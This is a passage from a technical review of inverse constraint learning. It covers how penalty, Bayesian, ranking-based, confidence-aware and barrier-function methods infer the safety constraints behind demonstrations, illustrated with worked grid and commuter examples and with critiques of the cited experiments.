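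The comparison used Scobee and Sastry's 9-by-9 grid with deterministic moves, hard constraints and ten independent sets of 100 demonstrations. When every ζ of at least 0.6 counted as a ban, the penalty method beat the greedy algorithm's best result with few demonstrations and roughly matched it with more. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) add in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* that a cut-off above 0.7 gave fewer false positives but a worse fit to the demonstrations. They chose 0.6 by checking against the true constraints, as Scobee and Sastry had done for their threshold of 0.1.

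The 2021 and 2022 papers then tested soft constraints on random grids, with six constrained states and a start and goal at least eight moves apart. In one version, each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. The method almost never added a constraint that did not exist, and these false positives fell sharply as demonstrations increased. The 2021 paper also counted missed constraints and found few. The 2022 paper dropped that count, on the grounds that demonstrations provide little evidence about blocked states that no sensible path goes near.

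The constraints in these tests were nearly hard. The penalty was 50 for violating one and 4 for a straight move, so a walker would violate a constraint on purpose only to save more than twelve moves. Most violations in the recordings were probably accidental. The tests show that the method can handle accidental violations, but they provide little evidence about how it handles deliberate ones.

In a final test, the method learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid and used them as a starting point on another, where the start, goal, colours and constrained states had all moved. Over 50 random grids, this gave higher rewards and a closer fit to the new demonstrations than starting without them. A penalty on a colour or a type of move can carry over to a new grid, but a penalty on a particular square is useful only if that square is still constrained.

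### A probability for every set of constraints

The greedy algorithm and the penalty method each return one answer. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead computes a posterior distribution, the probability of each possible set of constraints given the demonstrations.

In the ten-cell grid, the greedy algorithm banned both K and N after one recording of the walk along the top, but its answer doesn't show how uncertain those bans are. Suppose that, before the recording, each of K, L and N had an independent 10% chance of being forbidden. By Bayes' rule, after the recording K and N each have a 33% chance of being forbidden and L has a 24% chance, while the chance that all three are open is 27%. The recording is evidence that at least one cell is forbidden, but not enough to conclude that any particular one is. An observer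 could then ask for a recording of the walk from S to C, which would show whether K and L are open. Papadimitriou and colleagues name this kind of active learning as one use of the posterior.

Even with a posterior over constraints, a single violation in the demonstrations rules out a hard constraint. The method therefore represents each constraint as a binary indicator with a finite penalty, which makes violations unlikely but still possible.

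Suppose a commuter with β = 1 crosses by bridge nine times and by tunnel once, and the prior probability of a rule against the tunnel is 1%:

| Penalty for using the tunnel | Likelihood gain from the rule | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 710 | 88% |
| 5 | 330 | 77% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.5% |
| Infinite (a hard ban) | 0 | 0% |

The nine bridge trips support the rule at every finite penalty, and the tunnel trip counts against it more heavily as the penalty grows. The conclusion now depends on the penalty the observer assumes. Papadimitriou and colleagues treat the penalty as unknown and infer it together with the indicators.

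Their method can also learn from fragments of trajectories, and even from unconnected state-action pairs, because it can multiply the probabilities of separate choices without knowing how each trajectory began or ended. They report that it infers constraints more accurately and produces safer policies than earlier methods. The method is computationally demanding because each new guess about the constraints requires a new policy. A hierarchical version reduces the computation by inferring constraints in parts of the environment and then combining the results.

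### Ranked groups of demonstrations

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, dropped the assumption that every demonstration is an example to follow. A person sorts the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the method looks for penalties that explain the ranking. (Papadimitriou's doctoral thesis, *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, presents this method alongside the Bayesian one.)

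For a demonstration i from a better group and j from a worse one, let r̄ be the average reward per step, including penalties. The model gives the probability that the person prefers i as

P(i over j) = exp(βr̄_i − m) / [exp(βr̄_i − m) + exp(βr̄_j)].

The margin m is how much better the first group is meant to be. With m = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. For example, a person might rank a bridge trip worth −2 above a tunnel trip worth −1. Without a penalty, the model gives this ranking a probability of 27%. A penalty of 5 on the tunnel raises it to 98%. If the person adds that the bridge is better by a margin of 2, the same penalty gives 88%, and raising the penalty to 7 brings the probability back to 98%.

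The formula compares two recorded trips, so it needs no partition function over all possible trips. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to compute a new policy for each guess. It picks a feature at random and either flips its indicator or changes its penalty slightly. It keeps the change if the likelihood rises, and otherwise keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. At the end, it returns the most probable constraints and penalties.

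Papadimitriou and Brown illustrate the need for margins on a 3-by-3 grid with one acceptable path, one bad path and a third slightly worse than the bad one. A complete ranking of the three doesn't show how large the gaps between them are. When the person ranking them adds that the first gap is about twice the second, the inferred penalties come closer to what that person meant.

In a larger test, a point moved through the plane past two obstacles with true penalties of 10 and 100. From three groups of 60 demonstrations, the method identified both obstacles and penalised no other features. A version without on-off indicators penalised features that were not constraints. Margins brought the larger penalty closer to its true value, but they relied on the simulated expert's advice that one gap was about four times the other. That ratio matched gaps in the true rewards, and a real person might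 find it hard to supply.

They also compared the method with *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which infers constraints that hold on average over a run. The task was to find the position beyond which a simulated robot incurs a penalty. For a half-cheetah with the limit at 8, the mean squared error was 0.07 for the ranking method and 70 for the older one. For a four-legged robot with the limit at 10, the errors were 0.2 and 103. The older method placed both limits near the robots' starting positions. The ranking method was also six to seven times as fast.

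The ranking method had 100 good runs and 100 runs labelled bad, while the older method had 200 good runs, some of which crossed the limit without being labelled. Much of the difference in results may come from the labels. A labelled breach is evidence for a constraint, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method any breach rules that constraint out. But getting these labels requires someone to break the rule or simulate breaking it. Comparing recorded runs also gives up the evidence the original method relied on, which was that nobody took a path that would otherwise have been better.

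### Choosing a level of confidence

Constraints that are too strict have different consequences from constraints that are too lax. A car maker, for example, might accept many unnecessary bans to avoid missing a necessary one. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu et al., 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level λ and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ. The method drops the single best estimate but still assumes that the demonstrators are infallible.

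The method asks what fraction of people would judge a given trajectory safe, and represents its uncertainty about that fraction with a beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. The distribution's two parameters act as counts of evidence for and against safety. The method then uses a cautious value, which the true fraction should exceed with probability λ. If all the comparable demonstrations suggest that a trajectory is safe, the values are:

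| Comparable demonstrations | Average estimate | Value at 70% confidence | Value at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With few demonstrations, high confidence makes the constraint strict, but more data allow a looser constraint at the same confidence. The user can also test whether there is enough data by setting a target reward. If the best policy under the inferred constraint falls short of that target, the user needs more demonstrations or must accept less confidence.

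A neural network produces the counts by comparing the trajectory with every demonstration. Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on the five robots of the 2022 benchmark, with random noise in the movements. At 70% confidence, the learned policies broke the true constraint in fewer than 30% of runs for every robot except the pendulum. On the walker, with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence in steps from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, violations settled below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and reward rose as demonstrations were added.

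These results show that the confidence setting controls how cautious the policy is, but they are weaker evidence that a setting of 70% delivers 70% confidence. The setting is meant to specify how often the inferred constraint is strict enough, whereas the experiments measure how often a policy breaks the true constraint. These rates can differ because an inferred constraint that is slightly too lax could lead to a violation on every run. The network also learns its counts by making the demonstrations more likely, so nothing ensures that the counts match the real strength of the evidence. In a separate check on 500 simulated trajectories, half of them permitted, the method's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than those of VICRL, the benchmark's probabilistic method, for four of the five robots.

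Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee a policy without violations and is slower than its predecessors. Training on the robots took 80 hours on average. Stocking and colleagues' corrected formula gives the probability of a constraint in one line for the small problems they studied.

### Noise at the boundary

Sensor error can also make a recording show a constraint violation. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) studies this problem when the constraints are known but the weights in the demonstrator's cost are not.

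They start from the KKT conditions, which Chou and colleagues used to find constraints. In these conditions, a constraint has an effect only where the path touches its boundary. With continuous measurement noise, the chance that a recorded point lies exactly on the boundary is zero. The standard estimator therefore leaves out every constraint and distorts the cost to account for the demonstrator's restraint.

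Rickenbach and colleagues replace each constraint g ≤ 0 with a penalty proportional to max(0, g), which is zero inside the permitted region and rises steadily outside it. With perfect recordings, they prove, this gives the same cost weights as the KKT method. With noisy ones, they average the penalty over the noise. If the noise in the direction of the constraint has standard deviation σ, and the average recorded value of g is μ, the result is

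σ p(μ/σ) + μ P(μ/σ),

where p and P are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The slope of this function is P(μ/σ). It is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.16 at one standard deviation inside and 0.02 at two. A point just inside the boundary therefore counts as partly in contact with it, and the noise level determines by how much.

They tested this on three simulated systems, with ten demonstrations in each of ten repetitions. The table gives the average error in the cost weights, whose true values lay between 3 and 10, at a noise level of 5%:

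| System | Standard KKT method | Breaches treated as contact | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Pendulum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Simplified car | 373 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

The middle column shows results for a simple fix that treats any point beyond the boundary as touching it. This fix did slightly better for the mass on a spring, but it cannot help when noise moves a point inwards. For the car, the smoothed penalty also kept the error below 1 when the noise doubled and the observer's figure for the car's length was wrong by up to 5%.

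The method requires linear constraints and a known noise level. Constraint inference should likewise weigh a reading one centimetre over the line according to the sensor's accuracy. The method does not account for a driver who actually crossed the line.

### Safety without an explicit constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros go furthest from the original method, because theirs never identifies a constraint. It learns only how to act, and it assumes that the demonstrations are safe. A classifier estimates the probability p that a state resembles those the demonstrators visited. The method then replaces the task reward r with

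p r + (1 − p) log p.

In a familiar state, the agent receives nearly the full reward. At p = 0.01, it receives almost none of it, plus a penalty of about 4.6. The method values each action by adding up these rewards over future steps, so an action that leads from a doubtful state back to familiar ones can still have a high value. This keeps the method from rejecting a whole trajectory because of one unfamiliar step. A second rule discourages values in unfamiliar states from rising above an estimate taken from a matching demonstration.

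They tested it on four simulated tasks, with 40 demonstrations of each by people using a keyboard. The table gives the average reward, followed by the average safety cost, over three training runs:

| Task | No constraints | VICRL | Papadopoulos and Vouros | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
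| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

The method reduced the safety cost by between 30% and 92% compared with an agent that ignored safety, and it avoided VICRL's worst losses of reward. But the human demonstrators incurred no safety cost and earned more reward on three of the four tasks. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the limit on values in the first task, the average cost fell from 34 to 29, although it varied much more between runs. It is hard to tell from only three runs how much the limit contributes.

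Without an explicit constraint, nobody can inspect what the agent has learned or apply it to a different reward. Also, because the classifier measures familiarity, it cannot distinguish a dangerous state from a safe one that no demonstrator needed to visit.

### A broken rule or a mild dislike

Once a method allows violations, it can confuse a firm rule that people occasionally break with a preference that they occasionally override. Suppose two commuters cross the river, both with β = 1. The first is forbidden to use the tunnel but takes it anyway on 1% of trips, whatever the alternatives are like. The second is allowed to use the tunnel but dislikes it, so the tunnel's true reward for that commuter is −6.3 instead of −1. Both take the tunnel on 1% of trips, the bridge on 72% and the ferry on 27%. No number of recordings of this task can distinguish the two commuters, and the penalty method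 gives the tunnel a penalty of 5.3 in both cases.

The difference appears when the alternatives get worse. If floods reduce the rewards of the bridge and the ferry by ten each, the second commuter takes the tunnel on more than 99% of trips, while the first still takes it on 1%. An agent that learned the penalty from the first commuter would therefore break the rule on almost every trip. An agent that made the opposite mistake, treating the second commuter's dislike as a ban, would avoid the tunnel during the floods even though that commuter would use it.

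Recordings from before the rule existed could separate the two cases. So could recordings of trips with different stakes, provided the first commuter's lapses do not depend on what there is to gain. If they do, the commuter is weighing the rule against the gain, and a penalty may be the right description. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the underlying question of whether an observer can include constraints in the reward and use ordinary reward inference instead.

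## Which constraints demonstrations can and cannot reveal (2023 to 2026)

Telling one hard ban from another can be as difficult as telling a rule from a dislike, even if the demonstrators never break a ban and the observer knows the reward and β and has unlimited recordings.

In the six-cell grid, this observer eventually sees every walk from S to G that the constraint permits. The recordings contain no other information about the constraint, since the rewards fix how often each permitted walk appears. The grid's 512 possible constraints produce only 26 different sets of permitted walks, so the observer can at best narrow the constraint down to a group of constraints that permit the same walks.

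### Three ways for a ban to stay hidden

Some bans cover options that nobody would choose anyway. A perfect optimiser takes S-M-G whether or not the top row is open. This walk uses two of the nine pairs, so all 2⁷ = 128 possible constraints on the other seven produce identical recordings. A less careful walker reveals a little more. At β = 3, with nothing forbidden, about 0.5% of walks pass through C, so it takes about 610 recordings before the chance that none includes C falls below 5%. At β = 5, it takes about 33,000. The ban on a diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm never found also covered an option that nobody would choose anyway.

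Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the set of cost functions that fit a demonstrator's policy and restate the definition as two conditions. An action the demonstrator didn't take must have a higher expected cost than the demonstrator's own action if it would earn more reward, and must not have a higher expected cost otherwise. The second condition is a preference for small constraints. The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't imply this condition, because banning an action that earns no more reward would leave the demonstrator's policy just as good.

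Demonstrations also can't reveal whether a state is forbidden if it can be reached only through another forbidden state. Suppose B is forbidden and a walker who starts at S can reach C only through B. No recording will show whether C is forbidden too. The middle of any solid obstacle is hidden in this way, which is why Chou and colleagues could prove only an outer shell unsafe. Missing a ban on C does no harm while B stays closed, but if someone reopens B, an agent that doesn't know about the ban may enter C.

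Two constraints may eliminate exactly the same trajectories. If every recording shows S-A-B-C-G, 16 of the 512 constraints allow only that walk. All 16 give the recordings a probability of 1, so they cannot be ranked by likelihood. Liu and colleagues say that methods generally look for the smallest constraint set that best explains the data, but here three constraints tie for smallest, with two pairs each. Two of the three are the ban on M and the ban on both moves into M, and no walk that starts outside M could distinguish them.

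A new task can reveal a ban on an option that was unattractive in earlier tasks by making that option attractive. Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method finds the best policy for each task under the current constraint. It then picks the constraint that, averaged over the tasks, most penalises these policies relative to the demonstrators' policies, and repeats both steps.

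In the six-cell grid with nothing forbidden, perfect optimisers walking from S to G leave 128 possible constraints. Others walking from S to B have two equally short routes, through A and through M. Recordings of both routes show that three more pairs are open, which leaves 16 possible constraints. More tasks would reduce this number further, but they cannot reveal the middle of an obstacle that no task can reach.

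### States from which failure is certain

A car travelling at full speed two metres from a tree has not hit it yet, but it will. Careful drivers avoid that state as consistently as they avoid the collision, so recordings of their driving cannot show which of the two the constraint forbids. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, conclude that constraint inference recovers the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. The failure set contains only the states in which failure has already happened, while the backward reachable tube also contains every state from which failure is unavoidable.

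The tube depends on the dynamics. For example, a cart may be heading for a cliff, with its speed measured in cells per step. At each step, the driver can brake before the cart moves. Weak brakes reduce the speed by one per step, so a cart at speed 3 covers two more cells, then one, then stops. Strong brakes reduce it by two per step, so the same cart covers one cell and stops.

| Speed | Free cells needed with weak brakes | Free cells needed with strong brakes |
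|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |

A cart is in the tube if it has fewer free cells ahead than it needs to stop. An observer who watches only carts with weak brakes never sees one at speed 3 with two free cells ahead, and will conclude that this state is forbidden, even though the drivers' only rule was not to go over the edge.

Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policies for avoiding the failure set are also the best policies for avoiding the tube, because any policy that enters the tube goes on to fail, and any that stays out of it also stays out of the failure set inside it. The same reasoning justifies removing dead-end actions from a grid. The proof is less secure with disturbances such as wind, because the tube is defined by the worst possible wind, and a driver might pass through part of it unharmed in ordinary weather.

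They then show which of the two sets a common procedure returns. The procedure starts without a constraint and trains a learner on the known reward, with a bonus for entropy. It then fits a classifier to separate the states the learner visits from those the demonstrator visits. The best classifier gives state s the score

log [ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s)],

where ρ_L and ρ_E measure how often the learner and the demonstrator visit s. A state that the learner visits twice as often scores 0.69. A state that the demonstrator never visits scores infinity, which the procedure treats as forbidden. If the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model and so visits every state outside the tube, the infinite scores mark exactly the tube.

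The procedure therefore marks as forbidden everything the demonstrators did not visit, and the theorem holds only if they visited everything that is safe. Qadri and colleagues note that this assumption is more realistic when the demonstrations cover several tasks. A safe courtyard surrounded by obstacles would still break it. The unconstrained learner would enter the courtyard but the demonstrators could not, so the classifier would mark it as forbidden.

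In Qadri and colleagues' experiment, a simulated car had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and a sluggish one by up to 0.7. They trained demonstrators on about 200 pairs of starts and goals, ran the method of Kim and colleagues on the recordings, and calculated the true tubes separately on a grid of eight million points. The inferred sets resembled the tubes, and the sluggish car's set was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations covered poorly. They also suggest that earlier work missed the effect because it often used agile systems, which can turn away from an obstacle at the last moment, so that the tube is almost the same as the failure set.

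A constraint learned from a sluggish system makes an agile one too cautious. With such a constraint, the cart with strong brakes would keep three free cells ahead at speed 3 when it needs only one. Qadri and colleagues say that transfer from a moderately agile system to a sluggish one also causes excessive caution, but this does not follow from their assumptions. They assume that the sluggish system's tube contains the moderate system's tube. From any state outside its own tube, the sluggish system can stay outside that tube forever, and therefore outside the moderate system's tube too, so the learned constraint does not make it overly cautious. For example, a cart with weak brakes at speed 4 with six free cells ahead can stop without ever entering a state that the cart with strong brakes has to avoid.

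One proposal for recovering the failure set itself, left for future work, is to learn a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and keep only the states that all of them forbid.

### Turning the tube into a safety filter

For some purposes the tube is more useful than the failure set. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use it to build safety filters, which change a controller's commands only when they would lead to danger. The filter relies on a control barrier function B, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each moment, it picks the command closest to the original that satisfies

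dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall quickly when it is large, but at zero it may not fall at all, so the system never leaves the safe region.

This works only if every safe state has at least one command that satisfies the condition. A state from which a crash is unavoidable must therefore count as unsafe, and the complement of the tube is the largest safe region that meets this requirement. Engineers can calculate it when they know the failure set, but rules such as "don't tailgate" are hard to write as a set of states.

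Yang and Sibai start with the dynamics, a controller that ignores safety, and demonstrations by an expert who follows the controller except where it would be unsafe. Their program simulates the controller, labels the resulting states with the current inferred constraint, and trains B on the labels. It then simulates the controller with the filter switched on and updates the constraint to separate these filtered runs from the expert's. It repeats these steps to refine both the constraint and the filter. To save time, the program can train B only in the last round. In earlier rounds, it tries a grid of commands and, among those that do not lead to a forbidden state, takes the one closest to the controller's.

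Yang and Sibai tested the method on a simple robot in the plane, a car, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor. It outperformed two earlier ways of learning barrier functions from demonstrations, and performed nearly as well as a barrier function trained on the same data with true safety labels. The demonstrations suited the method because they came from the same controllers with correct filters added. They acknowledge that if an expert departs from the controller for reasons other than safety, the program will mark safe states as unsafe. A neural barrier function also lacks the guarantee that a calculated one provides.

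### Whether the constraint needs to be separate

Methods that learn a cost function c with a neural network often have three nested levels. The innermost finds a policy for the reward r − λc. The middle one adjusts λ, the weight on the cost, until the policy respects the constraint. The outermost adjusts c to separate the policy from the demonstrations. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue that the middle level is unnecessary.

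Their proof assumes that the class of possible cost functions includes every non-negative multiple of each of its members. For any cost function c in the class and multiplier λ ≥ 0, λc is then also in the class, so searching over c alone covers every combination of c and λ. For instance, a cost of 2 with λ = 3 is the same as a cost of 6 with λ = 1. If rewards and costs are also linear in the same features, ordinary IRL solves the constraint problem.

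They compared this simpler approach with MECL on the five robots of the 2022 benchmark, with five training runs each. Their full version added a penalty that keeps the cost near zero in demonstrated states, separate value estimates for reward and cost, and periodic resets of part of the network. It earned significantly more permitted reward than MECL on all four summary statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three of them. On half-cheetah recordings in which 20%, 50% or 80% of trajectories broke the limit, both methods had violation rates near zero, and the simpler method's lead in reward was significant only at 20%.

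These results show that the simpler approach is competitive, but its lead may have other causes. The two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and results varied widely between runs. When Hugessen and colleagues ran the three-level method with their own algorithm, none of the six settings they tried worked consistently on all five robots.

Yue and colleagues agree that a correction to the reward is easier to learn, but argue that it is less safe to reuse. They give an upper bound on the number of samples each approach needs for a given accuracy. Among other differences, the bound for constraint inference is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is about 11 at γ = 0.7 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Upper bounds alone cannot prove that one method needs more data than another, but the correction converged faster in their experiments.

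Their main objection is that penalties can fail in new environments, a known weakness. In one example with γ = 0.7, an agent on a 2-by-5 grid earns 10 for reaching the goal, and a forbidden cell lies on the shortest path. A correction of −3 on that cell reproduces the demonstrator's detour, because crossing the cell is then worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4. Yue and colleagues then raise the goal's reward to 20 and make 30% of moves random in four cells. Crossing is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell.

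For hard constraints, an inferred cost function provably keeps the agent away from every state-action pair that is forbidden and tempting in both environments, where "tempting" means that it would earn more reward than the demonstrator's choice. The guarantee does not cover forbidden options that were not tempting in the first environment. A new reward could make one of those options tempting, and neither a correction nor an inferred constraint would stop the agent from taking it.

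The trivial solution, which forbids everything undemonstrated, would also satisfy this guarantee. A further theorem therefore bounds how much reward can be lost in the new environment because of the inferred constraint. The bound depends on the error in the inferred cost and on how far the transitions have changed. However, on a 7-by-7 grid with eight moves and γ = 0.7, one of the bound's constants multiplies an error term by millions, so the theorem shows which factors affect the loss but doesn't give a useful estimate of it.

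The experiments support the objection. On four 7-by-7 grids, Yue and colleagues doubled the rate of random moves from 5% to 10% and raised the goal's reward from 1 to between 2 and 15. The learned corrections then led to unsafe policies, while policies trained with the inferred costs became safe. In a version with a soft constraint, they raised only the reward. The correction stayed safe up to a reward of 1.4 and failed from 1.6, while the inferred cost was still safe at 2. They got a similar result with a half-cheetah after increasing its rewards by 10% and adding noise to its observations.

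A soft constraint can also fail if the dynamics change. Suppose the permitted average cost is 0.8 and the true cost of a cell is 1. An inferred cost of 0.85 correctly rules out a path that always crosses the cell. If the dynamics change so that the path crosses the cell 90% of the time, the path's inferred cost falls to 0.765 and the agent takes it, although its true cost of 0.9 is still over the limit.

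The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hugessen and colleagues say the learned term equals the usual constraint function up to a constant multiple, so one can treat it as a constraint in a new task and find a new λ. They never recommended carrying it over as a fixed penalty. Yue and colleagues' tests do keep the penalty fixed, so they show the danger of reusing a constraint as a penalty, however it was learned. In the 2-by-5 grid, the correction is −3 on the forbidden cell and zero elsewhere, so the rule "never enter a cell with a negative correction" would restore the ban exactly.

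That reading isn't always possible, because a bonus on the detour would explain the same behaviour without marking the forbidden cell, and Yue and colleagues' definition of a correction allows such a bonus. Hugessen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by pushing the learned costs to be positive, and close to zero in demonstrated states. The evidence therefore supports learning the constraint in the simpler way, provided that the learned term can only penalize behaviour, and then enforcing it as a constraint. Neither paper tested this combination in a new environment.

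### Learning with less information

Both sides of this dispute assume a known reward, but *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner and colleagues, 2024) does not. As Qadri and colleagues describe the method, it calculates the average features of each safe demonstration across several tasks, then requires a new policy's average features to be a weighted average of these. If the constraint limits a weighted sum of the features, every such policy is safe. For example, if two safe demonstrations have weighted sums of 3 and 5, the limit must be at least 5, so an equal mixture of them, with a sum of 4, is also safe. The observer doesn't need to know the constraint's weights, its limit or the demonstrators' rewards.

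If the features are visits to state-action pairs and the constraint is a hard ban, a mixture of demonstrations can visit only pairs that some demonstrator visited. Allowing only those pairs is the trivial solution to constraint inference, but it is better suited to certifying safety because it never approves anything forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues assume a known reward but need neither known dynamics nor examples of unsafe behaviour. They learn a model of the dynamics from the safe demonstrations and use it to search for better paths, whereas many neural methods explore the environment during training and may break the constraint while doing so. Their program takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, changes the controls at random, and uses the model to predict the result. It scores the altered path by its predicted reward plus an estimate of the reward still obtainable from the final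 state. If the altered path scores higher than the original under the same model, the program treats it as a violation.

This applies the 2018 deduction of Chou and colleagues to short stretches of a learned model. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a path must break the constraint somewhere if the demonstrator is globally optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. The proof guarantees only that each path contains at least one bad state, but the program raises the average inferred cost of the whole path, so it may also mark harmless states on the way to the violation.

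On five simulated robot tasks, 92% to 100% of the paths the program selected violated the constraint. Zhang and colleagues report no figures for the rejected paths, so it is unclear how much the reward test contributed. The random changes had a standard deviation of 2, although the controls range only from −1 to 1, and on two tasks every selected path had already violated the constraint after one step. Changes this large might break the constraint whether or not they raise the reward.

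The method combines these imagined violations with the KKT conditions on the demonstrations, and each reduces the other's errors. A constraint learned from imagined violations alone rejected every transition in a separate test set, while one learned from the KKT conditions alone was usually too permissive. On a four-legged robot with a speed limit, for example, the constraint learned from the KKT conditions alone accepted 99% of the transitions, although only 77% were permitted. The constraint learned from both accepted 68%.

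On four mazes, the inferred unsafe regions overlapped the true ones by 71% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area), against 43% for ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from fixed recordings. For the robots, the table gives the average number of steps in violation during a 1,000-step run, over ten training runs:

| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
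| Four-legged robot, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The half-cheetah result is the least certain, because the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either method. ICSDICE also had 200,000 additional transitions from poorer behaviour, some of it unsafe, while Zhang and colleagues inferred the constraint from 50,000 expert transitions alone. However, they then filtered the additional transitions with the learned constraint and used the remaining ones to train the policies they tested. The results therefore show that the constraint can be learned without unsafe data, but not that a working policy can be trained without it.
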